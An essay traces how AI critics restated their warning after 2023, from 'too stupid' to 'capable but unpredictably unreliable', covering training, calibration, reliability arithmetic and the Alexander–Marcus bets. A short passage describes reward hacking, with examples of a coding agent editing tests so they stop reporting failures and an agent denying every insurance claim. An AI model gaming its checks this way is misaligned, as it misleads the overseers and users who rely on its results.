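# From "too stupid" to "unpredictably unreliable": how critics of AI restated their warning after 2023

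## The earlier warning that AI is too stupid, and the terms of the debate

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what makes it dangerous. Some fear machines clever enough to escape human control. In the 2010s a number of computer scientists replied that the danger was the opposite, because people were already causing harm by using AI that was too stupid for the work they gave it. This argument fit the software of the time, but it became harder to defend after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT introduced the public to language models, programs that generate text and that could soon write passable essays, answer exam questions and repair computer code. From about 2023 many critics changed their argument. They now tend to grant that the systems are capable, but object that the capability is uneven, that the systems present falsehoods as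 fact, and that nobody can foresee when they will fail.

Some observers see the restated warning as a sensible correction, and others see it as a retreat. Observers also disagree about how close it brings the critics to alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Those researchers have long worried about systems that are highly capable but untrustworthy.

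### Domingos's line and the argument under it

The best-known form of the earlier critique is a remark by Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington. UW CSE (2015), the university's department of computer science and engineering, reported it on its news page on 30 April 2015. The problem with machines, on Domingos's account, was not that they were getting too smart and might take over. It was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay that the New York Times first ran in November 2018, quoted a fuller version and credited it to the popular book on machine learning that Domingos brought out later in 2015. (Machine learning is software that works out its own rules from data, where older software follows rules that a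 programmer wrote.)

In *A world ruled by robots?*, an interview for the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, Kwang (2018) asked Domingos whether robots would come to rule people. Domingos answered that people are handing control of important things to AI, and that the machines make mistakes because they are not that smart. His argument is that harm follows when people deploy AI systems despite their incompetence.

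For the first step, Domingos relied mostly on AI's lack of common sense. In *Ten Myths About Machine Learning* (2017), he conceded that computers were good at many narrow tasks, but held that nobody really knew how to teach them the everyday understanding that a person brings to any task. In a September 2018 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, he gave the example of an AI that mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag blowing across the road. He also warned there that AI systems may take instructions too literally, so a passenger should think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs.

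The second step was hardly in doubt even in 2015. In *The Master Algorithm*, Domingos described the learning algorithms at work in an ordinary day. One picked a job applicant's résumé out of the pile. Others approved a credit card, recommended for or against a home loan, helped to grade the essays in a business-school entrance test and predicted for the police where crime would occur. Domingos presented most of this as good news (crime in the imagined city is noticeably down), but also cautioned in the prologue that such a widespread technology should not stay a black box, because opacity invites error and misuse. Someone with less confidence in the software could draw the warning from the same list of uses.

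Harm then follows without any assumption about what machines want. Domingos thought the idea of an AI turning on its makers was close to absurd, since people set its goals and can check its results. In the Scientific American article, an AI is no more likely to attack its users than a hand is to slap its owner. The total harm is roughly the number of decisions people hand over, times the share the system gets wrong, times the damage each wrong one does. A lender with a bad model and a million applicants does a lot of damage without any ill will.

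If AI is dangerous because it is incompetent, making it more competent should remove the danger, and Domingos openly concluded that the more powerful people can make AI, the better. Domingos was still giving the earlier warning in June 2023, in a newspaper article that calls the damage done by insufficiently intelligent AI "immeasurable". The blog post *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the article in English. Mitchell was less hopeful, arguing that bigger networks and more data would probably not give machines an understanding of the situations they face. For Mitchell, the most dangerous thing about AI was that people would trust it too much, and give it too much autonomy, without knowing its limits. Improvements in AI weaken this version of the argument less, because it depends more on the people who deploy the system.

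A lower error rate reduces harm only if the number and stakes of the decisions stay the same, but people tend to hand more over to a tool as it improves.

### Why competent models strain the first step

By late 2026 "incompetent" is a poor general description of the best language models. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. AI systems have also improved at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and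 Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Some of the old examples of AI's mistakes no longer hold. In 2018, Mitchell showed that Google Translate, given an English sentence about putting a pig in a pen, translated "pen" into French as a writing instrument. A current chatbot translates it as an enclosure.

So the first step no longer holds as Domingos stated it. The conclusion could still be true, because harm might come from something other than general stupidity. One possibility is failure that users cannot predict. A system that matches professionals on 41% of freelance projects falls short on the other 59%, and a client who knows only the average cannot tell which kind of project they have. Intuition is a poor guide, because the models' strengths and weaknesses do not match people's sense of what is easy or hard, a pattern called jaggedness.

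### How developers train a language model

Much of the later argument turns on what training rewards, so the process is worth setting out in order.

It begins with text prediction. Developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability near 1. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really did come next and nudges the numbers so that the real one becomes a little more probable. The quantity that training drives down is the average, over all the text, of

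−log P(next token | the tokens before it),

which is small when the model gave the real token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. To do well at this across physics papers, court records and computer code, a model has to pick up a great deal of physics, law and programming. But the score measures likeness to the text. Truth counts only so far as true continuations are the likelier ones.

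The model generates an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before generating the next. The software usually draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so an unchanged model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another.

A model fresh from this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore show it examples of good answers and then turn to human feedback. People compare two answers, A and B, to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference between the scores:

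P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The language model then writes many answers, and reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward, makes high-scoring ones more probable. The reward here is predicted approval. A rater who cannot spot an error may well prefer a wrong answer that reads better.

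Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a computer can check without human raters. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task thousands of times. A program compares each final number with the known solution, or runs tests on the code, and training makes the attempts that pass more probable. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from this stage. Because it rewards whatever passes the check, a model can learn to score well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

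This picture is less reassuring than Domingos's, in which people choose the goals and check the results. Developers do choose the goals, but they have to express them as likely text, approval scores and passed tests, and each of those can differ from what they intended.

### Capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system does what it can do.

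Suppose a shop tries two programs that read receipts, and each reads 90 out of 100 correctly. The first fails only on handwritten receipts, so the shop sets those aside for a clerk. The second program's ten errors have nothing visible in common, so the clerk must check all 100 receipts. The programs are equally capable on this test, but only the first saves much labour.

Reliability matters more for agents, which are language models that use tools (a web browser, a file system, a payment account) to act over many steps. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes a hundred-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, if errors are independent and it never fixes one. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, so the figure is a poor forecast for any particular system, but it shows how an agent can get almost every step right and still often fail the whole task.

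Brittleness is a kind of unreliability in which a small change in the input or the situation causes a sharp drop in performance. An invoice program is brittle if it works for months and then misreads every bill from one supplier because the supplier moved the date to the other corner of the page. Mitchell collected research examples from the years before chatbots. Programs that played a video game at superhuman level failed when somebody changed the background colour. Vision programs that had correctly labelled the objects in a living room began to mislabel them when researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner of the picture.

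Fabrication is false content stated as fact. For example, someone asks a chatbot when a small village museum opens, and it replies "ten to five, closed on Mondays", though it has no information about the museum and those are just the hours that many museums keep. Fabrication is usually called hallucination, though some writers prefer confabulation. In older literature, hallucination can mean something different. When Domingos discussed the risk of hallucination in 2017, he meant finding patterns that are not in the data, as when a search through phone records flags an innocent person.

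A fabricated answer would do less damage if it came with a reliable warning. One measure of that reliability is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The museum answer is a calibration failure if the chatbot gives such answers with near certainty and half of them are wrong. But in a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. A user who wants to know which of a model's answers to double-check needs discrimination above all.

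### Capable systems that cannot earn trust

None of these terms quite covers what worries alignment researchers. Misalignment, in the general sense, is a failure to get a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, though how much more the word should cover is contested. A misaligned system can still work consistently and with great skill. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, gives the example of a coding agent that is told to make a piece of software pass its tests and edits the tests so that they no longer report failures. In another of the essay's examples, an agent told to clear a backlog of insurance claims denies them all.

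The coding case differs from a plain blunder because the agent has to understand what the tests do in order to disable them. A benchmark that counts only passed tests would also score the result as a success. More capability may not help, because a more capable agent can find more ways to satisfy the letter of a request but not its intent. Alignment researchers fear the same problem at higher stakes, where a system is capable enough to be given important work, but its users cannot safely leave it unchecked and may not be able to check it.

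Yet the agent that edits its tests resembles the car that must reach the airport at all costs, since both take a goal too literally. Domingos's 2018 Scientific American article listed this literalness among the flaws of AI, right after its lack of common sense. The same behaviour can count as stupidity if one looks at what the system failed to grasp, or as misalignment if one looks at the goal it pursued.

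## The restated critique: capable systems whose failures cannot be foreseen

In 2018, Melanie Mitchell attributed AI's mistakes to a lack of understanding, but she has since become much more willing to acknowledge what it can do. Her essay *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, is the fullest statement of the restated critique, and it begins with AI's achievements. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and improved weather prediction and drug design.

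She went further that August in a Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She told the host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, that she would never have dreamed that training on huge amounts of human writing and images could bring AI this far. An AI had recently solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems by joining two parts of mathematics in a way nobody had really tried, and Mitchell was willing to call that creative.

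Her remaining criticism is that the systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't." A model that beats people at advanced mathematics sometimes gets a primary-school problem wrong. It may answer a question perfectly, then fail when the question is reworded in a way that any person would take to mean the same thing. It can write an incisive summary of a real book and an equally assured one of a book that does not exist.

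Mitchell calls this jaggedness. In people, one skill is decent evidence of similar skills, so an employer who sees a mathematics degree doesn't test for addition. Mitchell holds that this inference does not carry over to AI, and she objects for the same reason to giving AI systems exams meant for humans, such as the bar exam, which assumes that candidates have not memorised large portions of the internet.

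She told Strogatz that the risk is performance without competence, as when a student memorises a textbook problem and its solution but cannot solve a slightly different version. She and her collaborators see something similar when a chatbot writes a coherent little story and then fails, in odd ways, to answer questions about it.

The essay relies on a test by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but the detail about size could mislead a solver into subtracting five. Every model did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Mitchell dates the finding to 2025, which is a long time ago for language models, so it is better evidence that such gaps existed than that this one remains.

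### Reliability as a separate axis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar position by looking at AI products. In August 2024 they published *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They called capability and reliability "somewhat orthogonal", meaning that improving one need not improve the other. They argued that the techniques that get a system to 90% accuracy are unlikely to get it to 100%. Their example is a travel agent program that books the right destination nine times out of ten. Nobody would use it, because customers expect a product to do the same thing every time, as ordinary software does.

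In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, though they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology does.

The Princeton group later made the distinction measurable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They define reliability as consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means limits on how bad a failure gets. In *New Paper*, the post that announced the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature.

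*AI's Reliability Gap* (Nathan Witkin, 2026) grants that AI at its best does astounding things, but considers a system that succeeds at a task 80% of the time. Over four attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2^4, or about 99.8%, while the chance that all four succeed is 0.8^4, or about 41%. A developer who wants to impress people can quote a figure close to the first, even though a firm that has to run the task every day will get results closer to the second.

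Witkin's 41% is based on the assumption that the system has the same 80% chance of success on every task. Another system might always solve the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never solve the other 20. Its average accuracy would also be 80%, but its chance of solving a randomly chosen task four times in a row would be 80%, about double Witkin's figure. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would give both systems the same score.

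The two axes are less independent at high accuracy, though. At 99% accuracy, the same calculation gives a 96% to 99% chance of four successes, whatever the pattern of failures, because there are so few failures. So "somewhat orthogonal" seems right, but the claim by Rabanser and colleagues that the dimensions of reliability are independent of raw capability is too strong for very accurate systems, at least for consistency.

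### The argument step by step

None of these writers numbers the steps, but the argument they share can be laid out like this:

1. AI systems have uneven abilities, and people's sense of what is hard does not show where the gaps are.
2. When a system fails, it often states false content as fact, in the same assured style as a correct answer.
3. Failures come without reliable warning, either from the system's stated confidence or from anything else the user can see.
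4. So users cannot tell when to rely on an answer unless they check it.
5. So harm can grow as the system becomes more useful.

The critique's claims about unevenness, fabrication and the lack of warning are empirical, and the rest of it is inference. Researchers can measure each of the three, and a better model could make any of those claims false.

The inference about users is good if all the empirical claims hold. Someone who can't check an answer might still judge it by how hard the task seems, how the answer reads, or the system's stated confidence. Jaggedness makes apparent difficulty a poor guide, fabrication does the same for how the answer reads, and stated confidence doesn't help if it is as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

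This also means that a single good clue would do a lot to rescue the user. Imagine a model that is as jagged as ever and still invents book titles, but has excellent discrimination, with low confidence for nearly all its wrong answers and few of its right ones. Users would check the low-confidence answers and get on with their day. The lack of warning therefore carries more of the argument than jaggedness does, although jaggedness supplied the title of Mitchell's essay. (The Princeton tests found that agents' discrimination had improved on one benchmark and not on the other.)

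Users' inability to tell when a system will fail is also a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that they use chatbots and agents heavily and that working around the errors has become almost automatic. Practice evidently teaches experts something about where a system fails. Novices lack this knowledge, and what experts have learned becomes outdated when the developer releases a new version every few months.

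The step from there to growing harm needs an assumption that is about people: that they will rely on a system whose answers they have not checked, and will rely on it more as it improves. If they do, the sum behind Domingos's warning gains a factor, the share of mistakes that nobody catches:

harm = decisions × share wrong × share of mistakes uncaught × damage per uncaught mistake.

Suppose an office takes 1,000 answers a month from a system that gets 10% of them wrong. The staff have learned to be wary and catch 80 of the 100 mistakes, so 20 get through. A new model gets only 2% wrong, so the office starts taking 5,000 answers a month and mostly stops checking them. There are still 100 mistakes, but the staff now catch only 10, and 90 get through. More than four times as many mistakes do damage, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was.

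These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If the office had stayed at 1,000 answers and checked them as carefully as before, only four mistakes would have got through. Greater accuracy reduces harm unless use and trust together grow faster than the error rate falls. The new model can still be worth using despite the added harm, since the office now gets 4,900 correct answers a month instead of 900. But the example is enough to show that Domingos's conclusion, that making AI more powerful makes it safer, does not follow.

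### Two tools and a thousand answers

When two tools are equally accurate, like the two receipt programs, the one with recognisable errors is clearly the better choice. Rabanser and colleagues go further and claim that a system that fails in expected ways is preferable even to one that fails less often but unpredictably. That claim is worth testing on a case where the gap in accuracy is large.

Tool A answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It gets every question of one recognisable kind wrong, say the 400 that involve a date, so its user can catch all the errors by checking those 400 answers. Tool B gets 980 right, but its 20 errors could be anywhere, so its user has to check all 1,000 answers or accept 20 errors.

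A's user has fewer answers to check than B's, 400 rather than 1,000. But checking only finds the errors, and the user must then redo the wrong answers. A's user has 400 to redo and B's has 20. Suppose working out an answer by hand takes five minutes, so the whole batch would take 5,000 minutes without either tool. A's user can skip the checks and redo every answer about a date, since all of them are wrong. Whether B is better then depends on how long it takes to check one answer.

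| Minutes of work for 1,000 answers | If a check takes 1 minute | If a check takes 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A, redo the 400 recognisable failures | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tool B, check everything and redo 20 | 1,100 | 4,100 |
| Tool B, check nothing | 0, with 20 errors left in | 0, with 20 errors left in |

When checks are quick, B takes little more than half the work, even though its user trusts none of its answers. It breaks even when a check takes 1.9 minutes, a bit under two-fifths of the time it takes to answer by hand. Checks in mathematics and programming are often quicker than that. A computer can verify a formal proof, or run a set of tests on a program, in far less time than a person needs to write the proof or program. A summary of a long contract takes longer to check, because the checker has to read the whole contract to be sure that the summary leaves nothing out.

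B can also be the better tool even if nobody checks its output. Avoiding its 20 errors by using A takes 2,000 minutes, or 100 minutes per error, so if the average error does less harm than losing 100 minutes, it is better to accept the errors. This is true of plenty of work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention ad targeting, fraud detection and weather forecasting, where a system is useful as long as it beats what people had before, and they add that medicine also tolerates a lot of error. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, Narayanan used the consequences of errors to explain why AI tools that write research reports had proved more useful than agents that shop. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph in a report, but by the time someone notices a bad purchase, it has already cost money.

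A user who can't tell which answers are wrong may still know which ones matter most. If 50 of the 1,000 answers concern large payments, checking those 50 protects every large payment. If B's 20 errors are spread evenly, about 19 will remain, all in answers where they do less harm.

As a general rule, then, the preference for expected failures is wrong. It is much more convincing where checks are slow and a single error can be ruinous, or where the system acts on its own with no chance to check it. Rabanser and colleagues say something close to this in their recommendations. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. In the announcement, they also respond to the objection that people might tolerate a 1% rate of unpredictable errors. They say that high-stakes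 autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictability stops mattering. Tool B makes 20 errors per 1,000 answers. It would make one per 1,000 at 99.9% accuracy and one per 100,000 at 99.999%.

The table makes B look better than it should, because it assumes that a person who checks 1,000 answers finds all 20 errors. That person reads 49 correct answers for each wrong one, so their attention will probably slip at times. If they miss a quarter of the errors, five remain. At a public event in Princeton with Mitchell in 2025, which they wrote up as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan compared relying on AI with relying on autopilots, noting that pilots who suddenly have to take back control are often briefly confused.

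Some developers avoid the choice between the two tools by keeping an accurate system inside limits that everyone can recognise. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi company. It first deployed its cars, with safety drivers on board, in clearly marked areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather sunny. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. This approach works because it is easy to tell whether a street is inside the marked area. It is much harder to mark off the questions that a chatbot will get wrong, and if Mitchell is right about jaggedness, no boundary that a user would think of drawing will separate them from the questions it gets right.

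### What the critics think causes it

Mitchell traces the errors to the way language models learn, which is by predicting text that people wrote. Humans, by contrast, seek out information, intervene in the world to see what happens, have bodies, and mostly care about the consequences of what they do. She accepts that language carries an enormous amount of information about the physical and social world, but argues that any internal picture of the world a model may build from it is unlike a person's. This would explain why the errors surprise people. People predict others' mistakes by thinking about where they would go wrong themselves, and that doesn't work for a system that learned in a completely different way.

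At the 2025 event she said that the systems of the time lacked episodic memory (memory of one's own experiences) and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking, including how sure one ought to be). Narayanan had just described playing rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot. He let the chatbot move first, so he won every round. When he asked it why he had won, it would suggest that he must be good at reading robot minds.

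This causal explanation is the weakest part of Mitchell's case, and she qualifies it with "arguably". As the Yale Review essay itself explains, the later stages of training mean that the finished products are no longer simply language models. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which supports jaggedness. But he also thinks that a network that gets good at predicting words learns a model of the world in the process, which is awkward for her explanation. Evidently one can accept the pattern of failures and reject her explanation of it, and the numbered argument depends only on the pattern.

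Narayanan and Kapoor say less about minds. Narayanan told Mitchell that he was no expert on the internals of AI and studied its behaviour. They partly blame the technology itself, since they think perfect accuracy is intrinsically hard for anything that learns statistically from data. In 2024 they considered it an open question whether anyone could build a fully predictable product from components that behave partly at random. But they mostly blame what developers measure. A developer who runs a benchmark once and reports the average has no figure for consistency to improve. The Princeton group wants developers to run the same task many times, reword the instructions and deliberately make the tools fail. It also wants companies to set minimum scores before they let an agent work unsupervised.

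The uneven progress so far gives some indirect support to the engineering view. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration and safety have improved noticeably in recent models but consistency has not, and they take this as a sign that developers worked on the first two deliberately. If so, developers can improve a particular part of reliability by working on it. The pattern is only a sign, because the group did not see how the companies trained their models.

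Mitchell agrees with much of the complaint about measurement. Her essay describes a network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because it had learned that photographs of malignant lesions tend to have a ruler in them, which an accuracy score would not reveal. She would borrow control experiments from psychologists who study babies and animals, such as asking a model questions about a diagram without showing it the diagram, to see whether it needed the diagram to answer. She hopes for more from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. If it succeeds, she told Strogatz, people would learn what kinds of mistakes a system is likely to make. That would turn something like tool B into something like tool A, but with far fewer errors.

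Cotra offered a third explanation in her conversation with Narayanan. She suspects that capable systems are unreliable because they are weak in a few particular skills, above all noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from little data. She considers it misleading to call the systems excellent but unreliable, because they may be superhuman at coding, for example, while still below human level at these other skills. Her explanation is close to what Mitchell calls missing metacognition, except that Cotra thinks further progress might supply the missing skills and solve the reliability problem without years of data collection for each use.

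Narayanan replied that he thought a long delay most likely but "not logically required." In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he similarly said that his wider view, that AI will change society gradually, holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems that improve themselves. A sudden advance could also undermine the restated critique. If Cotra is right, one generation of models could learn to notice its own mistakes, and the claim that failures come without warning would become false fairly quickly, even if the models stayed jagged.

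## Whether the restatement is a retreat

Some people expect that if new models learned to notice their own mistakes, the critics would simply find another complaint. The blogger Scott Alexander made this charge in *My Bet* in 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. He described a cycle that begins when a company shows off an impressive new AI. Somebody, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows that it fails badly at a trivial task and argues that the task needs true intelligence, not clever pattern-matching. Within a few years a bigger pattern-matcher does the task, so the objectors make the same argument about a slightly less trivial one.

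If Alexander is right, critics fell back on "unpredictably unreliable" after losing each argument about what AI could not do. The claim is also suspiciously safe, because fixing a failure never counts as evidence against it.

### Five pictures and three trophies

Alexander's best evidence is a bet. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could not follow a complicated prompt. It drew most of the things the user asked for but mixed up which belonged with which, for example by putting lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. Getting this right takes compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the specified relations. A commenter called Vitor thought image models lacked it because they had no internal model of the world, while Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most of the trouble. They bet $100 on five prompts, including one for a child riding a llama with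 a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model given ten tries at each prompt got three of the five scenes completely right.

DALL-E 2 got none of the five scenes right. Three months later Alexander declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen, but the professional data labellers who checked them accepted only one scene. DALL-E 3 got two in January 2024. A newer Google model got three that December by Alexander's own scoring, and put the bell on the llama's tail for the first time. In June 2025 ChatGPT got all five on the first try, and Alexander claimed the win in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

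Text models followed the same pattern. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more, but GPT-4 could. An internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow.

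When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it solved 15 problems Marcus had used to expose GPT-3's failures. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had put those problems into the training data. Another tried a couple of reworded versions, and GPT-4 did just as well.

One of Marcus's favourite tests asks for a horse riding an astronaut, which is hard for a model that has mostly seen riders on top of horses. Marcus, in *Image generation*, reported in June 2025 that Google's Imagen 4 failed it four times out of four. Ten months later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle with a police car behind it. (The astronaut has prehensile toes, for some reason.)

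Commentators have also been too quick to announce that progress as a whole was over. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) counts three such announcements, starting with a Marcus essay from March 2022, and notes that nearly every measure of capability kept rising.

### What Marcus and Alexander agreed on

Alexander is right that the failures critics name usually get fixed, often soon. But Marcus also made a claim about failures nobody had named yet.

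In 2022 Marcus offered Alexander a bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, he and his collaborator Ernest Davis would find lots of failures in its reasoning about space, time and causes. Alexander turned it down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he agreed that they would. He argued that particular problems tend to disappear in the next release, which is compatible with Marcus's point that new ones would be easy to find.

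Their quarrel in 2025 was much the same. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that developers can train a model on any prompt that has been public for three years, so success on it shows little about new ones. He asked the same ChatGPT model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had already admitted that the model also failed his own harder prompt, which included a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper with a raven on its shoulder. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected that a system able to plan a picture and check it against the prompt would do better.

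Whether Marcus retreated depends partly on which claim he made first. In the interview *Not on the Best Path*, Hoffmann asked him about his technical objections, and he went back to an experiment he had published in 1998. He had trained small neural networks to repeat whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers written in binary. They could repeat new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so no training example had required the networks to produce a final 1. Marcus concluded that such systems work well close to their training data and break down far from it. So he held a version of the reliability claim more than two decades before GPT-4 was released.

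He did attach stronger claims to it, and some of those have failed. When GPT-4 came out, he called it both amazing and a failure in a post that Communications of the ACM republished. One failing he listed was that nobody could use it reliably to guide robots or scientific discovery. That was fair about GPT-4, but it poorly describes what language models now do in mathematics.

### Seven predictions from Christmas 2022

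Marcus's most useful forecasts are the "seven dark predictions" about GPT-4 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, which he made on 25 December 2022, before he or the public had seen the model. Three years after ChatGPT's release, Marcus (2025) reprinted the list in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* and judged that almost all of it remained true of GPT-4 and of every model since. His claims about GPT-4 and about later models need to be assessed separately.

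| Prediction | GPT-4 in 2023 | The best models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will make many stupid errors, and people will struggle to anticipate them | Held | Too vague about how many; the part about anticipation is testable |
| 2. It will reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world, and will not give reliable medical advice | Held | Failed for mathematics; the rest needs a standard |
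| 3. Fabrication will be common and easy to induce, and guardrails too weak or too strong | Held | Too vague: "common" has no number |
| 4. Other programs will not be able to use its output reliably | Mostly held | Failed on use, not on predictability |
| 5. It will be a "turbocharged pastiche generator" and not a general intelligence | Held | Failed on pastiche; people dispute the rest |
| 6. Alignment will remain a critical, unsolved problem | Held | Held, at little risk |
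| 7. Scaling alone will not produce trustworthy general intelligence | Not yet possible to score | Not yet possible to score |

Marcus's predictions about GPT-4 held up well. None clearly failed, and he made them against a lot of optimism. But many of them were safe. Few people who had used GPT-3 would have bet that its successor would stop making stupid mistakes, and Alexander had already declined to.

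The list fits current models less well, above all in mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A system that proves open conjectures is not producing pastiche. The FrontierMath score is also an average over a set of very hard problems, so it is not open to the objection that a single proof shows only what a system can do at its best.

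Whether the fourth prediction held depends on which part of it one stresses. Marcus wrote that nobody would be able simply to connect GPT-4 to a database or a virtual assistant "with predictable results." Developers now connect models to browsers and whole desktops. Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of agents. If the prediction was that language models would not be able to operate other software, it has failed. If it was about predictable results, Marcus can still cite the 41.4% score as good evidence for it.

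Marcus has good support on alignment. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as writing that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But it is fairly safe to predict that a hard problem will stay unsolved for a few years.

Both sides can claim to have been right about the last prediction. Marcus expected that making models bigger would stop being enough, and he points out that current models use calculators and run computer code. Lovely describes a shift around the end of 2024, when developers turned to models that work through a problem step by step and to more reinforcement learning. Size alone was not enough, but the systems that came next were still language models and mostly lacked the built-in knowledge Marcus had thought necessary.

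The remaining prediction, at the top of the list, is the restated critique almost word for word. Marcus published it before GPT-4 came out, so in his case the restatement was not an excuse made up afterwards. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, he reissued the list, replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimming a few lines. He kept his predictions consistent, but models changed enormously over those years, and readers cannot tell from a forecast that fits all of them equally well how much the problem has shrunk.

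Marcus's latest wording does concede something. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, a post of 13 November, Marcus (2026) recalls his warning that language models lack reliability and says that studies showing poor returns on AI investment seem to confirm it. He then grants that there is "an argument that things are improving", but replies that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. A year earlier he had called the core problems inherent to the technology. The post is mostly about falling share prices, and the mistake he admits is having expected high valuations to collapse sooner, so one shouldn't read too much into a sentence about reliability. Still, the claim that AI may not improve fast enough for its investors is much weaker than the claim that it cannot become reliable.

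The returns are also poor evidence of reliability. A firm can get little out of a dependable tool because it has not reorganised its work around it. An erratic tool can still benefit a firm if its mistakes do little harm.

### The bet on the end of 2027

Marcus has also made a bet that a panel of judges will decide. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The judges can count a task that no company has attempted if it looks feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

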